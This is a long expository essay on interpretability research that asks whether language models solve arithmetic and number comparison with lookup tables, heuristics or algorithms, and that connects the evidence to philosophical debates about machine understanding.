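Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make in such a test, including whether to disable whole components or single connections and what to replace the original signal with. They compared seven earlier studies, including the one on GPT-2 small's year circuit, and no two had made the same choices.

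The circuit for picking "Mary" over "John" originally scored 87% in a test that replaced whole components' outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices of method lowered the score.

There may be no single correct way to disable parts of a model. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer with a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit, but replacing its signal with the one from another text changes nothing, which makes it seem irrelevant. Miller and colleagues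 conclude that the method of disabling parts helps define the task.

Hanna and colleagues' replacement sentences differed from the originals only in the start year, so their method could miss a component that detects sentences about duration. The year circuit may therefore leave out much of what the model uses to recognise the task.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem: many explanations can fit the same network perfectly. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR without a mistake. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations of a function with only four possible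 inputs. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Larger models that perform more tasks might have fewer alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

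Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires repeating a token from earlier in the text. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

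One check of the circuit-comparison method used small transformers trained to follow two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. The method correctly found different circuits for the two rules. Circuit comparisons can therefore separate a general rule from a table when the two use different components, which may not be the case in GPT-2 small.

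Mahale's results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) are less reassuring. He analysed the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published methods. The most common conclusion was that the early layers were mainly responsible, and the second most common was that the late layers were. Two analyses disagreed 73% of the time. Differences in circuit size inflate this figure, and about a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Among circuits of equal size, analyses still disagreed 27% of the time about whether the early, middle or late layers dominated.

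The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept their method, while Mahale changed the method. As Miller and colleagues argue, a different method may test a different task.

Some researchers would accept several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Choosing the simplest explanation may not be enough, because two equally simple ones can be mirror images of each other.

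*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against finding "a circuit" and then calling it "the circuit", a claim that needs much more evidence. According to He and colleagues, one example proves that some circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every one of them.

Choosing between a table, heuristics and an algorithm is easier than finding a unique explanation. It doesn't matter if 50 explanations fit a model, as long as all 50 are algorithms. XOR is a poor guide because a table with four entries hardly differs from a procedure. On larger tasks, the three candidates predict that a model will get different numbers wrong.

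### Common, rare and close numbers

A model that looks up its answers should do best on the problems it saw most often in training. A model with an algorithm should do about equally well on common and rare numbers, once it has learned where each number belongs. Heuristics could produce either result. A rule such as "ends in 8" covers rare numbers too, but the model may have learned a narrow rule only for numbers that came up often.

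*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of several early GPT-style models with how often the terms in each problem appeared in their training text. The models did better on arithmetic and unit conversion when the terms were common. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth.

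A gap like this is evidence against a reliable algorithm for all the numbers tested, but it doesn't prove that the models used a table. A model might have a sound procedure but represent rare numbers poorly. Rare numbers are also more likely to be split into several tokens, and a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse found that a leading model's arithmetic depended on how its numbers were split, according to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026). A better test would use numbers that are equally common and vary how often they appear together, which should greatly affect the accuracy of a table of pairs but have very little effect on an algorithm.

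Bayat Makou and colleagues provide another reason for caution. In copying tasks, they found larger circuits for rare tokens but no reliable sign of a different computation. Copying is much simpler than arithmetic, though, so the same may not hold for sums.

Comparing close numbers is a test that depends less on frequency. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model that had seen 8,192 examples correctly chose the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People show a similar effect when they compare digits. Neither an exact comparison of digits nor a complete table would be less accurate on close numbers, so the result suggests that the model uses a rough sense of size, which is a heuristic.

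A cruder heuristic, comparing only the first digits, could produce much of the same pattern. It would get 300 and 600 right but be at chance on 450 and 480. Researchers could rule it out by testing 480 and 512, which also differ by a fifteenth but have different first digits.

GPT-2 small's most likely end year was valid in all of the main tests, so a frequency effect could not appear in its top answers. It could still appear in the sharpness of the model's cutoff, which did vary. If the cutoff is sharper for start years that are common in ordinary text, even among years equally far through the century, that would be some evidence for a table.

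### New pairs and new numbers

The simplest way to rule out a table of pairs is to test a network on pairs that weren't in its training data. The network that learned to add modulo 113 passed this test on about 8,900 pairs. A bag of heuristics might also do well, but it should fail on some pairs that its rules don't cover, or where they don't distinguish the right answer from its neighbours.

A network can fail a test on a completely new number even if it has an algorithm for all the others. If Nanda and colleagues had left 57 out of every training pair, their network would never have learned where to place 57 on its circles, so it would have failed on sums containing 57. Ito and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every basic element of a test to appear somewhere in training.

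*Nothing from Something* (2026) trains models on arithmetic problems without zero and tests them on problems that contain it. Some of the models had first learned from ordinary text, and others from text without numbers or arithmetic symbols. For the second group, zero is like the missing 57, so failure would be weak evidence that they lacked a procedure for other numbers. The first group could have learned something about zero from ordinary text, which makes the test fairer but makes it harder to rule out that they had already seen similar sums.

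### Longer numbers

According to Ito and colleagues, several studies have found that transformers struggle with problems longer than those in their training data. A problem with larger numbers requires different things of a model than a problem with more numbers. Ito's diagrams would represent both 4,812 + 3,075 and 4 + 3 as a single addition. Adding five numbers takes more additions, and a model that does them one after another needs more layers.

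A table should fail as soon as the numbers go beyond its entries. An algorithm should keep working until the model runs out of layers. Heuristics may fail in part, because rules about the last digit may still work when rules about the size of the answer no longer do. If the correct answer is 7,887 and the model gives 5,427, only the last digit is right, but an overall accuracy score would count this as an ordinary mistake.

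A gradual decline in accuracy is hard to interpret. Gemma-2-2b's accuracy fell smoothly as numbers got longer, at least within each family Sun identified. Heuristics could cause this, but so could a correct digit-by-digit procedure with a small chance of error at each step. If each digit is right 98% of the time, a two-digit answer is right 96% of the time and an eight-digit answer 85% of the time.

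### Removing weights that support memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove a model's memorised text and see which skills it lost as well. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when someone changes its weights in a given direction.

Each memorised passage is very sensitive to certain changes, but those changes differ from passage to passage. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average ten times as high. Directions with a low average are therefore more likely to support memorised passages, and directions with a high average are more likely to support skills that many texts require.

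Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. Each direction they considered in a weight matrix combines an input direction $j$ with an output direction $i$, and its estimated curvature is

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the layer's inputs typically point in direction $j$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss typically responds to changes in output direction $i$. In three late MLPs of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, the researchers kept the directions with the highest values, which together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

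The model could recite almost all of a set of memorised web passages before the edit, but only 3.4% of them afterwards. Some skills survived the edit much better than others.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

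On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy fell by about a third, from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one test of multi-step arithmetic, it fell by more than half, from 29.2% to 11.6%. Accuracy on logical expressions rose slightly, from 76.4% to 81.2%. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend much more than logic does on weights that the model uses for few texts.

This isn't the same as depending on memorised sums, because an exact procedure for addition would also be useful for only a small share of ordinary texts. If it helped with only one text in a thousand, its average curvature could be as low as that of a memorised passage, and the edit would remove it. Merullo and colleagues accept that the weights they removed might contain a precise structure, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, rather than memorised answers or narrow heuristics.

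Another of their results supports this caution. They compared their edit with an older method that trains a model to forget a particular set of passages. The older method also reduced recitation of similar web passages, to 6%, but GSM8K accuracy fell only to 61%, about 90% of the model's original score. However, the model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit, so it had kept much of its other memorised text.

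The pattern of errors would be more informative than average accuracy. If the edit removed table entries, particular sums should fail, especially rare ones, while similar sums stay correct. If it damaged an algorithm, many sums should fail in the same way. Breaking down the results by how common each sum is would directly test the table explanation. The researchers did a similar breakdown for facts, where the rarest kinds, such as who runs a company, lost up to 78% of their accuracy, while common kinds hardly changed.

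### Changing an intermediate result

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. They look for signals in the network that correspond to each of the algorithm's steps, then change an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm requires.

Suppose researchers find a signal that seems to represent the carry from the units column, and copy only that signal from 32 + 51, where the carry is 0, into 36 + 59, where it is 1. If the model adds column by column, its answer to 36 + 59 should change from 95 to 85, because the units digit should still be 5 but the tens digit should now be 3 + 5 + 0 = 8. The model couldn't have produced 85 by simply retrieving the total of either problem, since those totals are 83 and 95.

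A model that looks up whole sums has no carry to change, so its answer should stay at 95, or become 83 if the copied signal identifies the whole second problem. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit doesn't need a carry either, so its answer should also stay at 95.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of problems and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

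Lindsey and colleagues came close to this in their experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku on a citation year equal to 1959 + 36. They replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the last digit changed as expected, which is good evidence that the model uses that digit as an intermediate result. But both sums carry a 1, so the swap couldn't show whether the model uses a carry.

Swapping in the feature for 6 and 1 could tell the three apart. The last digit would become 7. Column addition would then give 1987, because with no carry the tens digit would be 3 + 5 = 8. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe would give 1997, the year ending in 7 that is closest to an estimate of about 1995.

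Passing such a test doesn't prove that a procedure is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found signals that matched each perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match the two algorithms to parts of the network. The risk of a misleading match is greater when a computer searches a large model for the best match, because the search can find a signal that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Swaps that produce an answer that fits neither original problem, such as 85, are still strong evidence against a simple table of sums.

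### One pass or written steps

A language model can also follow a procedure by writing down its intermediate results. It produces each token in one pass through its layers, and later passes can read the earlier tokens. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then "3 + 5 + 1 = 9", each step needs only simple sums, which the model could retrieve from a small table. The written calculation as a whole follows an algorithm, even though no single pass carries one out.

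Tests that allow written steps can't show how a model adds in one pass. De Varda and colleagues asked for the answer directly, but a model may still need more than one pass to write it. Models that use one token per digit need two passes to write 66, and the second can use the result of the first. GPT-2 small's prediction of an end year is a stricter case because the whole answer is one token.

In one of Merullo's examples, a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model could still write out the procedure but could no longer do the final sum. It wrote exactly the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but it answered 220, while the original answered 260. Most of the edited model's mistakes may not separate the two abilities this clearly.

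Written steps can also contribute less to the final answer than they appear to. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) tested small models on school mathematics problems with new numbers, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. When the researchers shuffled the written steps, a Qwen model kept 73% of its performance and a Llama model 81%. The models often seem to copy the final answer from a particular position in the text instead of following the argument again. However, they may have calculated the number they copy while writing the steps.

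### What each result would suggest

| Test | Expected with a table | Expected with a bag of heuristics | Expected with an algorithm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit transfer | Possible | Possible | Possible | GPT-2 small reuses its year circuit for prices |
| Common and rare numbers | Better on common pairs | Uneven | Similar, if the model represents both well | Razeghi and colleagues found gaps of over 70 points in early models |
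| Close numbers | No extra difficulty | Harder, if the rules are approximate | No extra difficulty | *Learning to Learn a Language* reports a fall from 97% to 68% |
| Unseen pairs | Failure | Many right, with gaps | Success | The modular addition network succeeded |
| Longer numbers | Immediate failure | Partly right answers | Success until layers run out | Ito and colleagues report that transformers often struggle |
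| Removing rarely used weights | Particular sums fail | Partly right answers | Many sums fail in the same way | Merullo and colleagues found that mathematics kept 66–74% of its performance |
| Changing an intermediate result | No separate result to change | Only the part covered by the rule changes | The answer changes as the steps require | Claude 3.5 Haiku's last digit changed as expected |

### An experiment on the year task

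GPT-2 small saw every two-digit number many times in training, so researchers can't test it on a start year it hasn't seen. But they could train two new models of the same size on the same text, with different passages removed from each.

For the first model, the researchers would choose ten numbers, including 47, and remove every training passage in which one of them comes shortly before a larger two-digit number. This would remove ranges that start at 47 and rising series that contain it. They would keep passages in which 47 is the upper end of a range. The model could still learn from these where 47 belongs in the number order, because a range that ends at 47 can start at 46 but not at 48. For the second model, they would do the same with ten other numbers, so that each model would be the control for the other.

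The test prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1747 to the year 17". If the first model has a comparison procedure that uses each number's place in the order, it should give 48 a higher probability than 47, by about as much as the second model does. The control is needed because the heads in the year circuit also push the model towards repeating the start year.

If the first model has a table, the table has no entry for 47. The model might use the entries for 46 and 48 instead, since those numbers probably have internal signals similar to 47's. The entry for 46 allows both 47 and 48, and the entry for 48 allows neither, so an even mixture of the two would treat 47 and 48 alike.

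| Start year | Is 46 allowed? | Is 47 allowed? | Is 48 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for 46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entry for 48 | No | No | No |
| Correct answer for 47 | No | No | Yes |

Hanna and colleagues' cutoff sharpness measure would not detect this, because it would compare 48 with 46. Both borrowed entries exclude 46 and one allows 48, so a table could pass that test.

The experiment wouldn't distinguish a table with borrowed entries from a bag of overlapping heuristics, because both would produce a blurred cutoff in roughly the right place. Its results would also apply to the new models, not to GPT-2 small. Since He and colleagues found that models with GPT-2 small's architecture can differ internally, researchers would need to repeat the training several times.

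A less demanding test would use the original GPT-2 small. Researchers could run the sentence about the war with start years of 1740 and 1750, average the signals that the attention heads send to the MLPs, and patch in the average. If the MLPs read a position on a common scale, there should be one cutoff at about 45. If they retrieve table entries, they may mix the entries for 40 and 50, which would leave the years from 41 to 50 at an intermediate level, with one step after 40 and another after 50. The MLPs never normally receive such a signal and might respond to it in some other way, so a clear result would be stronger evidence than an unclear one.

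## Would learning an algorithm amount to understanding?

If the last of these experiments found a single cutoff at about 45, that would be good evidence that GPT-2 small has a real comparison procedure. It would not show that the model understands that 45 is more than 32, or that wars end after they begin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a machine can carry out a perfect procedure without understanding anything about it.

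### Competence without comprehension

In 1868, a critic of Darwin named MacKenzie complained that the theory of evolution turned reason upside down, because it implied that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett (2009) agrees in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* that the theory implies this, and he thinks it is true. Natural selection produced hearts and eyes without any knowledge of how to make them.

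He credits the mathematician Alan Turing with a similar discovery about calculation. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Many had mathematics degrees, but Turing realised that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was. Each step depended only on the symbols in front of them and their current state of mind. A machine could go through a matching series of states, and so do arithmetic perfectly without knowing anything about it.

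Dennett finds the same thing in animals. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for itself, but it doesn't need to know that this is the reason for the behaviour. A caddis fly larva makes a sieve for catching food that works much like a lobster trap. People who design lobster traps can explain the traps' features, but nothing in the larva, or in natural selection, represents the reasons for the sieve's features.

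The Economist's review *How humans became intelligent* calls "competence without comprehension" one of the main slogans of Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Dennett told Big Think that people wrongly treat comprehension as the source of competence, when it is an effect of having many competences. His view is nearly the opposite of what the slogan could suggest, which is that comprehension is a separate ingredient that machines and cuckoos lack.

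Dennett also thinks comprehension comes in degrees. There is no exact moment when a child begins to understand numbers, and as a machine's abilities grow, it becomes harder to insist that it understands nothing. Living cells contain trillions of protein machines that are not alive, and Dennett asks why comprehension should be the one thing that uncomprehending parts can't build.

If he is right, whether a model uses an algorithm and whether it understands are different questions. An algorithm makes one competence reliable, while comprehension depends on how many related competences there are and how they work together. A pocket calculator uses exact algorithms but has almost no comprehension. A shopkeeper who estimates a bill with rules of thumb may understand a great deal, because she can also notice that a total is too high, predict the effect of a discount and explain the bill to a customer.

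Dennett gives no way to measure how much a system understands, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for necessary and sufficient conditions. He may be right, but the lack of either makes his view hard to apply to a disputed case such as a language model.

### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent.

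His best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by lookup. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and outputs the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

Block's lookup-table machine is a problem for Dennett because it has every conversational competence and apparently no comprehension. The best reply is that nobody could build it. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but a list of all the sensible hour-long conversations would still be impossibly large. Any real machine that converses well must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way, so good conversation is evidence of something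 better than a table. Block's argument is about what is possible in principle, so this reply doesn't refute it, but it does limit what the argument can show about real machines.

The reply doesn't help with the year task, though, because GPT-2 small could easily store a table of 97 entries. So we still have to look at the processing, as Block argued.

Block's argument shows only that some kinds of processing are not enough for intelligence. It does not show that an algorithm would be enough. It also does not count against every use of stored answers, since even the method that compares tens and then units relies on 45 stored facts about digits.

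John Searle went further and argued in 1980 that no program is enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, you sit in a room and carry out a program by hand. You receive notes in Chinese and follow English instructions to choose which Chinese characters to send back. Your replies convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but you don't understand a word. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains that Searle was arguing against Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell it from a person in conversation.

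In a numerical version, ten unfamiliar shapes replace the ten digits, and a person is given the 45 facts about which shape beats which. By comparing the left-hand shapes and then, if they match, the right-hand ones, this person could choose the larger number in all 4,950 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99 without knowing that the shapes were numbers. A curious person might notice that the facts put the shapes in a single order, and would then know something about "greater than", but noticing this isn't part of the procedure.

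The usual reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese either, so the whole system might understand it even if the person in the room doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions, do the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. Dennett calls Searle and those who share his view "mind creationists", but the label isn't an argument. His question about uncomprehending parts is more serious because Searle has to explain why understanding would be an exception, though the question doesn't show that the right program would be enough for understanding.

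*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* asks how long people can keep denying that computers understand, now that neural networks form their own internal representations and new variables. Searle could reply that these are only more symbols that mean nothing to the machine.

Searle and Dennett therefore agree that a machine can have a perfect algorithm and no understanding, but they disagree about whether adding more competences would ever change this. For Searle, whether a program uses a table, heuristics or an algorithm makes no difference to understanding.

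### Compact mechanisms as a kind of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect the two questions much more closely. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
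- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects these representations into facts, such as which pieces are on an Othello board, and may update them as the facts change.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. A model has it when it stops relying on memorised cases and uses a compact procedure that produces them all.

Their main example of principled understanding is the network that learned to add modulo 113. They argue that it meets the conditions philosophers usually set for understanding an explanation, because it relies on real mathematical facts, handles thousands of sums with one principle, stores much less than a table of answers would, and gives the right answer for pairs it has never seen. On this account, replacing a table with an algorithm is itself a gain in understanding.

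Beckmann and Queloz don't think every algorithm amounts to principled understanding. Many language models contain induction heads, attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "Jordan". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is a general procedure. But it doesn't connect any facts, so Beckmann and Queloz treat it only as a step towards principled understanding.

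A pocket calculator is a harder case for this account of understanding. It also relies on mathematical facts, covers a huge number of sums with a compact mechanism and handles sums nobody has entered before. If that is enough for principled understanding, the calculator understands addition.

Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But someone could use Gromov's formulas to set the weights of such a network without training it. A trained network with the same weights would work in exactly the same way. If both networks understand modular addition, it is hard to deny that the calculator does too. If only the trained one does, the mechanism doesn't determine whether a network understands.

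They could also accept that the calculator has a very limited kind of understanding. They already call the network's understanding "crystallized", because its procedure is fixed after training and can't adapt to a new kind of problem. Dennett could accept most of this too, since he thinks comprehension comes in degrees. The disagreement would then be largely about how little comprehension is enough to count as understanding.

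### Explaining a rule without following it

People often test understanding by asking for an explanation. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes models that pass this test but fail at the task they explain. When asked to compare 9.9 with 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) said that 9.11 was larger. It also calculated 9.11 - 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is -0.79. GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) also said that 9.11 was larger. Yet both models could explain how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 also compared the two numbers correctly when it used them as a teaching example.

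Zhang sees this as the reverse of what Dennett described, because the models seem to comprehend the rule but can't apply it. This holds only if a correct explanation counts as comprehension. Dennett points out that language lets people pass on information they don't understand, so he could say that reciting a rule is just another competence. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it had added two numbers, which also suggests that explaining and calculating are separate skills.

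Zhang blames the way transformers learn from ordinary text. One reason is that numbers pick up associations from outside mathematics. Llama-2-7B continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Another reason is that MLPs store patterns because they can't calculate exactly. The modular addition network is a counterexample for a limited set of numbers, but Zhang doubts that such tidy procedures survive training on mixed text.

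The third reason is that models keep explanations apart from calculations. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. Inside Llama-2-7B, the instructions clustered separately from the other two forms. This is weak evidence, because instructions use very different words from equations, so we would expect them to cluster separately even if the model could use one to guide the other.

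*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of the mistake by attributing it to tokenization. Models often receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and may compare the 11 with the 9 in 9.9. An answer from Qwen2.5-7B in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) fits this well. The model first compared the whole numbers in 9.11 and 9.8 correctly, then decided that .11 was larger than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Here the model followed its own incorrect explanation, so there was no gap between what it explained and what it did.

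The question is also ambiguous. The blog of the testing tool 16x Eval points out that 9.11 comes after 9.9 if they are software versions or chapters. This ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because a model treating the numbers as software versions would have no reason to subtract one from the other. But wording seems to matter. In *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, Java Tech Enthusiast reports that putting the numbers before the question often corrected the answer. Like GPT-2 small, these models may have a usable procedure that some wordings fail to activate.

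*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that probes trained on the later layers of several open models identified the larger of two numbers more than 95% of the time, although they did worse when the numbers were close. The models may therefore represent comparisons that they don't always use, though a probe can't show whether a model uses the information at all.

Zhang predicted that the problem would persist in larger and newer models unless their architecture changed, but newer models appear to do better. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll on an AI company's website, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly and gave correct reasons. One answer from each model is not much evidence, and this question is famous enough that developers may have trained their models on it. But all four models in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than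 9.12?* were also right about a less famous pair. Grok 4.3 did misidentify the deciding digits as the hundredths instead of the tenths, which is a small case of competence without comprehension by Zhang's standard.

Zhang's argument is about models that answer without written reasoning or tools, since answers produced with those aids don't show whether a model could make the comparison in one pass. But a model that writes out its reasoning can use an explanation to guide what it does. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters rewrote 8.9 as 8.90 and correctly concluded that it was larger than 8.11. Zhang regards written steps as a workaround rather than a solution. That seems too dismissive, because people also write out sums they can't do in their heads, and we don't usually conclude that they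 don't understand arithmetic.

### Shortcuts and procedures in people

People also use a mixture of methods for very simple sums. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler timed young children as they added small numbers and asked how they had solved each problem. The children said they had counted up from the larger number (for 3 + 9, "10, 11, 12") on well under half of the problems. On others, they said they had remembered the answer, counted from one, turned the problem into an easier one (9 + 4 becomes 10 + 3) or guessed. Yet their average times fitted a theory that children always count up from the larger number.

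Children could be wrong about their own methods, but their times supported what they said, because the theory fitted best on the problems where they reported counting up. In other research, Siegler found that the same child may solve the same problem in different ways on different days. Adults remember the answers to most one-digit sums but use shortcuts and procedures for some.

The averages made several methods look like one, and the same could happen in research on language models. If a model retrieves some answers and calculates others, a circuit identified from average effects over many prompts may combine two mechanisms that rarely work together.

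Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general procedures. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Other mechanisms can override the better ones. For example, researchers have found circuits that follow the logical form of an argument, but models are still less likely to label a valid argument as valid if it contains an odd premise such as "All apples are vegetations".

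Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but argue that people, unlike language models, can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think the mixture of general principles and heuristics in language models is a reason to trust the models less, because we can't tell from a good answer which of the two produced it. However, they don't think the mixture rules out understanding.

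Their example about apples is weak evidence of a difference, since people are also more likely to reject valid arguments when the conclusions are hard to believe. The point about overriding shortcuts is stronger. A child who answers 6 + 9 from memory may still understand addition. The child can check the answer by counting and may notice that 25 would be much too large. We judge the child's understanding by these other abilities, not by the method used for that one sum.

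A mixture of mechanisms therefore doesn't by itself count against understanding. It would if a model had a sound procedure and some heuristics but didn't tend to rely on the procedure when the two gave different answers. Qwen2.5-7B's answer about 9.11 and 9.8 may be an example. The model began with the right procedure, but the comparison of 11 with 8 decided the answer.

### What each position implies for the year task

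The positions disagree about how much it matters whether GPT-2 small's year circuit contains a table or an algorithm.

| Position | If the circuit is a table | If the circuit is an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | A narrow competence with almost no comprehension | A narrow competence with almost no comprehension |
| Block | No intelligence | Intelligence is possible, but an algorithm isn't enough to show it |
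| Searle | No understanding | No understanding |
| Beckmann and Queloz | No principled understanding | A limited kind of principled understanding |
| Zhang | What his theory predicts | Evidence against his view that MLPs only store patterns |

Beckmann and Queloz list the greater-than circuit among those they say show language models using general, reusable algorithms. This goes beyond the evidence, since the circuit could still be a lookup table. By their own standard, we don't yet know whether GPT-2 small has any principled understanding of the comparison.

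There is slightly more reason to think the model has conceptual understanding. Goodfire found one feature for both years and prices, which is a little like having one representation for many appearances of the same thing. But the feature favours large numbers whatever the start year, so it matches the concept of a later year poorly.

Dennett's cuckoo is probably the best comparison. Events end after they begin, which is a good reason to predict a later year. Training rewarded GPT-2 small for predicting later years, but the model doesn't have to represent the reason. It also favours later years even when a sentence gives the end year first, as we would expect from a routine that runs without any understanding of its purpose. Dennett says that acquiring a tool for thinking and using it wisely are different skills, and GPT-2 small seems to have only the first.

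To find out whether a model understands the order of events, we would therefore need to test more than its choice of end year. We could ask it to choose an earlier year when a sentence calls for one, to notice that a war can't have lasted from 1732 to 1715, or to work out whether someone born in 1740 could have fought in a war that ended in 1732. A model that did all of these with heuristics might understand more about dates than one with a perfect algorithm for choosing the larger of two numbers.
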